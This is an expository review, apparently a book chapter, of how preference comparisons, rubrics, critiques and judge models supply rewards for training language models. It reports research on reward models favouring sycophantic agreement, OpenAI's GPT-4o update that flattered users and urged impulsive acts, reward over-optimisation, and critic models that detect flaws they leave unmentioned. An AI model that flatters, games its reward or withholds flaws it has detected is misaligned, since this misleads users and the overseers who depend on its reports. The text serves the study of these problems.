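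The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the reply that agreed with a misconception to a correction without explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so flattery can't explain their errors. They had no internet access, so they had to judge by how convincing each reply was.

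The test was hard because the researchers had chosen each agreeing reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. In another experiment, they instructed a model to agree with the user, had it write 4,096 replies to each prompt, and used the reward model to pick one. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply agreed with the user about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have chosen such a reply only 25% of the time, when none of the 4,096 was truthful. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a reply that agreed with the user even though a truthful one was available.

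To see what people favor in ordinary preference data, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection using 23 features, then fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

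A larger and newer analysis from Meta makes the effect look smaller still. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They built a grader, itself a language model, that first judges whether the user's claim is valid and then how far the reply goes along with it. On 299 examples it matched the majority of three human labels 92% of the time. They applied it to three collections of human comparisons:

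| Collection | Who chose | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena users still favoured the more agreeable reply, by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter, since Arena users pick whichever reply they personally like and Community Alignment annotators may be thinking more about values.

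These results weaken the claim that people generally reward flattery, but the training data may still encourage it. A reward model that sees many valid claims may learn to favor agreement, and then favor it for invalid claims too. Training can also amplify a small gap, as it does with length. Agreement has other sources as well. In one experiment with a small model, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when a judge model's grading instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played them down. Placing a profile of the user before the question raised it by 7 points across 14 models, without further training.

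### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 this happened in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

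The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. None of them tested for sycophancy, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, according to measures that included side-by-side preferences, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and later called this the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from earlier that week, the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

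A thumbs-up rates a single reply, so comparisons alone did not cause this failure, but they did not detect it either. A user who has just been encouraged to quit their medication or confront their boss can tell at once whether the reply was pleasant, but not what will happen if they act on it. OpenAI's account is an early assessment without figures, and outsiders can't check how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed.

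### Training too hard on a reward model

In the cases so far, people's choices differ from the goal. Over-optimisation adds the errors that the reward model makes because it learns from a limited number of choices.

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of replies at every stage of training, and asking people each time would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead of people, and defined its score as the true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model and tracked the large model's score.

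They optimised in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-$n$, leaves the policy unchanged: it writes $n$ replies and the small reward model picks one. A larger $n$ means more optimisation. In both cases they measured how far the output had moved from the original model's, using $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. The true score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

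Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first and $\beta$ how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. (This $\beta$ is not the size of the KL penalty.) With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ in the best-of-$n$ formula, quality rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, where the gain is 1.25. At $d = 5$ the gain is back to zero, and beyond that the replies are worse than the original model's. Since best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, the peak in this example comes at about the best of 1,400 replies. The small reward model's score keeps rising past the peak, so it doesn't show where the peak is.

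Gao and colleagues found the best-of-$n$ formula using $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks in true quality, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly learned anything. Larger policies didn't over-optimise more than smaller ones. The KL penalty made training settle earlier, but at any given distance from the original model the true quality was the same with or without it. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping the training sooner, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the exact settings.

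The stand-in judge could not be wrong, because its verdicts defined the truth. The whole decline therefore came from small reward models learning those verdicts imperfectly. With human labellers, any errors in the labels would add to this problem, and more labels of the same kind would only train the reward model to reproduce those errors more accurately.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that skip the separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. It shows that skipping this model does not prevent the decline from overoptimisation. The reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts are used in place of the true score. Adding a correction for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

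Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given number of comparisons lets a policy improve. In their simplified model, the quality of replies follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in quality can't exceed

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

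where $p$ is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is fairly simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and nothing is known about the rest. The policy can't do better than choose the best of the replies it knows about, and the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of $\log m$. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by just 37%. The formula also implies that developers should let the policy move further from the original model only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows.

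Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the stand-in judge. The highest quality that the smaller reward models reached followed the square root of the logarithm of $M$ very closely, though a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest model. Growth proportional to $M$ or its square root fitted much worse. The pattern held even when noise reversed a third of the labels. The experiment used no human labels and didn't train a policy, so it supports sharply diminishing returns more than any exact figure.

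### Long and specialist work

Judges are weakest when a text is long or technical, and using experts only partly solves this. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons that more than 736 clinicians made between answers to clinical questions. The clinicians also scored each answer from −2 to +2 for accuracy and harmlessness, with negative scores for misleading or unsafe content.

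GPT-OSS-120B, the most preferred model in the comparisons, received a negative harmlessness score in 18.0% of ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, second from last in preference, received one in only 6.8%. Comparing these rates requires caution because the models didn't all answer the same questions, and some had to interpret heart traces from images, which they did very badly. Lower preference also didn't always go with fewer failures, since GPT-4o came last in preference and had a high failure rate.

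Elhassan and colleagues' analysis of individual choices is more informative. They tried to predict which answer a clinician preferred, first from differences in accuracy and harmlessness and then from "surface" features. The surface features predicted the choices slightly better, but they included the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length. Clarity and completeness are real merits in a medical answer, so the result shows that preference and safety are different things more than it shows that clinicians are easily impressed.

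Lawyers did reasonably well at a similar task in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Practising attorneys compared pieces of legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality, and their choices matched the intended order in 66.9% of cases. When many choices were combined for each task, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. The intended levels came from different prompts, so they are only a proxy for true quality. Even so, the errors of individual attorneys mostly cancelled out, which wouldn't have happened if they had all shared a bias towards the worse text.

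For some work there may be no experts to ask. In a 2018 talk at EA Global London, Amanda Askell gave the example of an AI system that controls many industrial robots, whose overall behaviour might be too complex for anyone to judge. She proposed breaking such judgements into smaller questions, like whether one action by one robot will have a certain result, until a person can check each one.

### Helping the judge

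*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) applied this idea to novels. A model from the GPT-3 family summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Labellers compared summaries at each step and only had to read the short text being summarised, not the whole book. About 5% of the final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones, but many of the others read like lists of events. This suggests a limit of the method, since a theme that runs through a whole novel may not be visible in any one section, and a detail lost in an early summary can't be recovered later.

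Another approach is to have a model point out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to critique summaries, and labellers who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Critiques helped even with summaries that people had written to mislead. However, the researchers' measurements suggested that models can detect flaws that they don't mention in their critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that a model that critiqued code sometimes reported errors that weren't there, which could mislead the person it was meant to help.

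In debate, two models take turns arguing for different answers, each can expose the other's mistakes, and a person decides who wins. Askell gave the example of someone choosing a bicycle. One model recommends a road bike because it is easier to ride on the local hills. If the hills matter most to the buyer, the other model can say nothing true that would change the decision, so it should concede. The buyer learns the decisive reason without reading hundreds of reviews.

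She described a trial in which two people debated what was in a photograph that the judge couldn't see. One of them lied, and at the end they could reveal a single pixel. Judges generally reached the right answer. She had too little data to be sure whether this held for a debate on quantum computing, a subject the judges didn't understand.

Later experiments gave firmer results. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about stories that the models could quote from but the judges hadn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, against 60% without a debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used judge models and found mixed results on tasks where the debaters didn't have this advantage. Askell had also raised a more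 basic worry, that debate may train models to appeal to judges' prejudices unless the judges are reasonable enough, in which case it may bring out their better judgement.

### Is the comparison at fault?

Critics of preference training object that comparisons teach a model to please. They argue that a person who chooses between two texts reports which one they like, so a model trained on many such choices learns to produce text that people like.

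Defenders of pairwise comparison can reply that the fault lay in the judge's lack of information, not in the format. Their best example is the robot hand, where adding a few white lines fixed the problem while the labellers went on comparing clips. Explanations similarly helped corrections of misconceptions. The reward model almost never scored bare corrections above flattery, but it usually scored explained ones above it. Ratings, including a thumbs-up, also have the same faults. Crowdworkers who marked texts one by one for errors trusted the assertive ones too much.

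The reply applies to most of the evidence on confidence and misconceptions, where labellers wanted the truth but couldn't recognise it. It works less well for the GPT-4o update. Users who enjoyed the flattery hadn't misread the responses, and a critique of each one might not have changed how they felt about it. They didn't know the consequences, and nobody could have told them when they rated the responses.

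The clinicians are the hardest case for the defenders. They had the expertise and scored both answers for accuracy and harmlessness themselves, yet in a substantial share of comparisons, the answer they preferred had scored no higher on safety than the one they rejected. Many of these may have been ties, which clarity or completeness could reasonably decide. In the rest, the clinicians preferred the answer they had scored as less safe. They had been asked which answer was better without being told how much safety should count.

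## What should judges be asked when there is no correct answer?

The clinicians' choices between medical answers left no record of how much weight they had given to safety. Researchers have tried several ways of getting more out of a judge than the name of the winner. Take this request as an example:

*Write a short letter of condolence to my colleague Maria, whose father has died. I never met him, but she used to leave early on Fridays to take him to his chess club. Keep it under 100 words, with nothing religious.*

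Suppose a model writes two letters to a woman whose father has died. Letter A expresses sympathy, recalls the Fridays at the chess club, and adds that at least he had a long life. Letter B offers condolences and help with "anything you need", in phrases that would suit any bereaved person.

A labeller who has to pick the better of two condolence letters might choose A for its warmth, or B because A contains the phrase "at least", which can hurt someone who is grieving. The choice can reflect everything the labeller noticed, including things nobody thought to put in the instructions. But the record shows only which letter won, not why, or whether either letter is fit to send.

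### How much better is it?

The smallest change is to let labellers call a tie or say how strongly they prefer the winner. In the 2017 experiments, a tie put half the weight on each clip. A tied pair adds 0.69 to the loss when the two scores are equal and 1.13 when they are 2 apart, so training pulls the scores together. A tie still doesn't show whether both letters are good or both are bad.

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, uses the strength of a preference to learn more from each comparison. If people strongly prefer A to a third letter, C, but only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C, even though nobody compared B with C. The method can estimate strength from what the labeller states, how quickly they answer, or how many labellers agree. One person's four-second answer may indicate the same strength as another's ten-second answer, so the method can compare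 answering times only within one person's answers, and it uses only the order of the times.

Take one strong and one weak preference. Let $s_1$ be the winner's lead over the loser in the strong one, according to the reward model, and $s_2$ the lead in the weak one. The predicted chance of seeing them in this order is

$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

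The 1s represent an extra entry with a lead of zero, which always comes last in the ranking, so training also pushes both leads above zero. With leads of 1.7 and 0.5, the chance is 42%. If the reward model swaps the two leads, the chance falls to 17%. The Bradley–Terry model would treat these two cases alike, because both have the right winners. With only one comparison, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

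Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, where four people compared each pair of replies. A reward model trained with agreement as the measure of preference strength scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2, a test on other data, than one trained the ordinary way. It also reached the ordinary model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. Stated strength added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Answering time did poorly, perhaps because the recorded time included filling in reasons and other marks.

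The measure that worked is the expensive one because several people must judge each pair. It can also mislead, since ResponseRank treats a 3–1 vote as a weaker preference than a 4–0 vote, even if the one dissenter feels strongly. ResponseRank discarded ties and did not train a language model on the resulting scores.

### What is wrong with it?

*Fine-tuning language models from human preferences* argues that collecting more labels and averaging them doesn't remove all the practical difficulties of an ambiguous question. It proposes instead asking labellers to describe the problems with a text or suggest a correction, but it did not test this. One reader of Letter A may name "at least" and another the missing offer of help, and neither has to decide which fault is worse. A labeller who finds no fault has nothing more to do.

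Researchers have to turn a description into a training signal because it isn't a number. The simplest way is to train the model to imitate the corrected text. Hancock and colleagues did something similar in 2019, when they asked people what a dialogue system should have said instead. Other researchers have trained reward models that convert critiques into rewards for particular words or passages, so training can target the sentence at fault.

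*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques to restart stalled training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several replies to a prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the policy writes eight letters to Maria that all contain a hurtful remark and all score 0, none is above average, so it learns nothing from them.

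In their method, a judge model writes a critique of each failed letter. The policy then sees all the failed letters and critiques together and writes new versions. If one of these earns a reward of 1, it replaces a failed letter in the group. The group's average reward is now 1/8. The new letter is 0.875 above that average and the other seven are 0.125 below it, so training can continue.

A good critique of Letter A would be "Cut the remark about his long life, and keep the chess club." It identifies the sentence to change and how to change it, which neither a comparison nor a total score does. But it doesn't show how good the letter is overall, and another reader may find the remark comforting. Somebody also has to judge whether the new version is better, so Huang and colleagues still need a reward. *Reward Engine* (2026) also cites work by Stechly and colleagues in which prompting a model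 again could account for gains that others had credited to critique, so a fair test would include rewriting without a critique.

### Which one fits the principle?

Labellers, or a judge model in their place, can also compare texts under a written principle. Aggarwal and colleagues describe AI feedback as a way to depend less on costly human preferences. The best-known early example is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which used AI feedback to make a model less harmful. A judge model received two replies and one principle from a written list, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful reply. The probability it gave each reply became the label.

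The loss from the 2017 work can use such labels directly. If the judge gives Letter B a probability of 0.8, B gets a weight of 0.8 and A gets 0.2. Anthropic trained a reward model on these labels and human comparisons of helpfulness, then used its scores to train the policy. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harmlessness, at a similar level of helpfulness.

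The winning letter can depend on which principle judges are given. "Choose the letter less likely to hurt a grieving person" favours B, while "Choose the letter that shows more personal knowledge of Maria" favours A. A written principle makes the reason for a choice public, but applying one principle at a time doesn't show how to weigh the two considerations.

### Rubrics

A rubric can give each of its criteria a weight. Gunjal and colleagues used them for training in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, have GPT-5 write a rubric for each prompt before the policy has produced any replies. A judge model then marks each criterion "yes", "part" or "no", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the rubric score is the weighted average. Here is an invented rubric for the letter to Maria:

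| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses sympathy for her father's death | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Recalls the Fridays at the chess club | 3 | Yes | No |
| Offers help | 2 | No | Part |
| Suits a colleague, not a close friend | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| **Rubric score** | | **0.80** | **0.60** |

Letter A wins because the rubric's author didn't consider that consolation can hurt. Adding a fifth criterion, "doesn't play down the loss", with a weight of 4 lowers A's score to 0.57 and raises B's to 0.71. The rubric shows exactly why a letter won, but it can't penalize a fault its author didn't foresee.

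Weng and colleagues therefore add two other scores. A judge model gives the whole reply a mark from 0 to 10, and a program checks whatever it can, such as the word limit. With all scores converted to a range from 0 to 1, the reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

where $s_r$ is the rubric score, $s_c$ the share of program checks passed, $s_g$ the mark for the whole reply and $\alpha$ its weight. Suppose both letters pass the program's checks, and the judge gives A 3 out of 10 for the whole letter and B 6. With $\alpha$ at 1 and the original four criteria, A gets (0.80 + 1 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.70 and B gets (0.60 + 1 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.73. The mark for the whole letter has caught the remark that the rubric missed.

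On RewardBench 2, the rubric alone scored 77.0, and the mark for the whole reply scored 80.0. Combining them raised the score to 84.7, and adding the program checks raised it to 85.1. Judging criteria separately therefore seems to catch different things from judging the whole reply.

The researchers also trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with different rewards and otherwise identical settings. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and WritingBench tests writing:

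| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Existing reward model trained on preference data | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Mark for the whole reply | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and mark for the whole reply | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, mark and program checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Written criteria did much better than the preference-trained reward model on checkable instructions. On writing, which has no answer key, the two did almost equally well. Written criteria still did much better on writing than a single overall score for the reply, so spelling out the criteria helped the judge model even on a subjective task.

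### Five kinds of feedback on one model

Another way to anchor a judgement is to compare every attempt with the same strong answer. The reward is 1 if the attempt beats the reference and 0 otherwise. The developer can now learn that neither letter to Maria beats the reference, which comparing the two letters with each other wouldn't show. However, a win means only that a reply is better than this one reference, and a policy that always wins gets no further guidance.

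Huang and colleagues tested this design beside four others. They trained Qwen3-8B on 7,500 prompts taken from real conversations, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. GPT-4o had written the reference answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the rubrics. The average covers six scores on five tests of open-ended tasks:

| What the judge model did in training | Average | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.0 | 63.3 |
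| Rated each reply from 1 to 10 | 63.0 | 69.6 |
| Compared it with the reference | 67.0 | 68.1 |
| Rated it from 1 to 10 with a rubric | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| Compared it with the reference and wrote a critique | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| The same, with failed attempts and critiques pooled | 69.3 | 70.8 |

Giving the judge either a rubric or a reference to compare replies against improved results by about 4 points on average, with little difference between the two. Adding a critique of one reply at a time did not improve on the reference alone, while pooling failures across replies added about 2 points.

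On creative writing, by contrast, plain ratings did better than comparison with a reference, perhaps because one good story is a poor standard for judging a very different one. With a second policy, Llama-3.1-8B, the rubric scored 68.1, compared with 64.1 for plain ratings and 63.0 for comparison with a reference. GPT-4o judged all the tests, which may have favoured models trained against its own answers. The gaps on creative writing are also small enough that another training run might change the ranking of some methods.

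### A judge that reasons first

Aggarwal and colleagues tried to use one kind of judge for every task. Unlike an ordinary reward model, their judge is a language model that writes its reasoning before it gives a score. It can work with or without a reference answer and read one reply or several together.

They trained the judge, Qwen3-32B, before using it. A small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, answered each problem in a hard mathematics set 16 times, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked the answers right or wrong. From these they built a balanced set of 18,774 examples. The judge earned a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched GPT-OSS-120B's. The trained judge then supplied the rewards for training the small policy, with the usual KL penalty.

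The training problems were of the hard-to-verify kind. The table gives the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions, whose answers are easy to verify, and on a set of physics problems, whose answers are not:

| Source of the reward | Reference answers | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary reward model for mathematics | No | 36.1 | 16.2 |
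| The small policy model as its own judge | No | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, not trained as a judge | No | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | No | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Rule-based program | Yes | 35.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | Yes | 43.2 | 19.4 |

The reasoning judge clearly beat both the ordinary reward model and the program. When the researchers gave the program problems it could verify, the policy scored 39.6 in mathematics, still below the 43.4 it reached on hard problems with a judge and no reference answers.

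Before training, Qwen3-32B was about 16 points more accurate as a judge when it had the reference answers, yet the policy ended up about equally good with or without them. Evidently, a judge that makes some errors can still be useful for training.

Training the judge helped only when the judge was more capable than the policy and learned from the policy's own answers. Training the small model to judge its own answers brought no improvement. Judges that learned from other models' answers led to mathematics scores of 41.1 and 40.4, slightly below the 41.9 with the untrained judge.

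The experiment on tasks with no correct answer was smaller, using 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Qwen3-1.7B judged its own replies in pairs, scoring each from 0 to 10. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, compared with 43.0% with the better of two ordinary reward models. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, its win rate rose from 6.9% to 14.7%, but it reached 15.8% with one of the ordinary reward models. Reasoning gave a large advantage in mathematics, where there is something to work out, and at best a small one in creative writing.

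### One reply, two or three at a time

Aggarwal and colleagues also varied how many replies the judge saw together. The policy wrote eight replies to each prompt, and the judge scored them in one of four ways:

| Replies judged | Judgements per prompt | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| One at a time | 8 | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
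| Each beside one randomly chosen reply | 7 pairs, in both orders | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| Every pair | 28 pairs, in both orders | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Every set of three | 56 sets | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

Judging every pair worked better than judging replies one at a time on all three measures. Judging sets of three helped further only on the hard prompts. On creative writing, the margins of error are about 1 to 2 points, so the order of the last three methods is uncertain.

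Comparison may have done better here because it used more judgements. A reply gets one score when judged singly but 14 in the full set of pairs, and averaging those 14 removes much of the judge's inconsistency. The researchers did not test 14 single ratings of each reply. Repeated ratings made up much of the difference in the earlier experiment on job application letters, so they might do so here. Comparing each reply with one random reply, which needs far fewer judgements than the full set of pairs, brought gains of only about 1 point over single ratings.

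### Matching the question to the task

The right question depends on why the task has no answer key. The table gives a design for each of the four reasons, and the support for it:

| Why there is no answer key | What to ask | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Many answers are equally good | A mark for the whole reply, a short rubric for what the request fixes, and permission to call a tie | Some experiments, with mixed results on creative writing |
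| Criteria compete | A rubric with weights, plus a mark for the whole reply; or a list of faults | Experiments for the rubric and mark; argument for the list of faults |
| The judge can't check the answer | Agreement with a reference, or a more capable judge that reasons first | Strong experiments, but in mathematics and physics |
| Values conflict | A comparison under a stated principle, with a record of who disagreed | Argument |

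Part of the evidence on tasks with many good answers comes from "Ties", a category of RewardBench 2 that tests whether a reward model scores several correct answers about equally and above the wrong ones. Weng and colleagues' judge scored 88.6 on Ties with a mark for the whole reply, 91.8 with a rubric and 97.3 with both. But a question like "name a colour of the rainbow" has a list of right answers, unlike a task such as writing a letter of condolence.

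The experiments show that a rubric helps a judge model apply weights to competing criteria, but they can't show that the weights are right. Weng and colleagues did not compare different ways of setting the weights.

When judges can't check the answer, asking about strength of preference or taste doesn't help, because labellers can be unanimous, feel strongly and still be wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues' results support using a better-equipped judge, but every problem in their experiments had a correct answer. Applying the results to medical advice, for example, would be an extrapolation, since even the best available judge may be unsure.

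No experiment can settle a conflict of values. *Constitutional AI* showed that a model can learn from a judge that applies written principles, but Anthropic chose those principles. Agreement among judges, the most useful signal in ResponseRank, is a poor guide when values conflict, because judges on both sides of a split vote can feel strongly.

The letter to Maria belongs mainly in the first row and partly in the second. A developer could use a program to check the length, a short rubric for the chess club and the tone, and a mark for the whole letter. A critique would help when every attempt has the same fault. None of these methods can show whether the letter would console Maria, because she is the one grieving, not the labeller or judge model.

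### Do rubrics replace comparisons?

Supporters of rubrics can point to Weng and colleagues, who built their reward without human comparisons and found that it raised the average score of all four policies they trained, by 4.7 to 8.7 points. The criteria exist before training starts, so anyone can read them and object. Every reply to a prompt is also judged by the same criteria, whereas two labellers comparing letters may each apply their own standard.

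Critics answer that somebody still has to decide what a good letter is, and now does so by writing the rubric. The rubric's author does affect the scores. When Weng and colleagues had an open model write the rubric instead of GPT-5, the rubric's score on "Ties" fell from 91.8 to 80.9, and its overall score from 77.0 to 75.0. With the other two scores added, the overall loss was only 0.6 points. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about Baichuan-M2, a medical model trained with rubrics. Its reward still depends on people, because medical records, conversations and the standards in the rubrics determine what the judge learns to reward.

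Aggarwal and colleagues go further and call rubrics a special case of their method, because a judge that reasons can work out suitable criteria itself. They did not test their judge against one with a rubric. A developer who relies on unwritten criteria also gives up a rubric's main advantage, which is that people can read it in advance.

Many developers use both. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, a model uses a rubric for good debugging and editing to compare two programs that both passed every test. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of a stronger model, though less so late in training. In OpenRS, a method that Weng and colleagues discuss, a model writes the rubric after seeing both replies. Such a rubric could include the unforeseen remark in Letter A, but the standard then changes from one pair to the next. Large commercial projects also use written criteria. According to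 the survey, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used explicit criteria both to produce training data for its model Kimi K2 and to train the policy.

Writing a rubric still takes judgement, as the critics say, but it can be worthwhile because colleagues can argue once about whether a condolence letter may say "at least" and then apply the answer to thousands of letters. A labeller settles the same question silently in every comparison. But comparisons remain the obvious way to find out whether a rubric is any good. *Reward Engine* tests its reward against counterexamples before using it, and RewardBench 2, where Weng and colleagues tested theirs, checks whether a reward ranks better replies above worse ones. To test a rubric for the letters to Maria, a developer would have to show people pairs of letters, ask which is better, and check whether the rubric scores the preferred letters higher.
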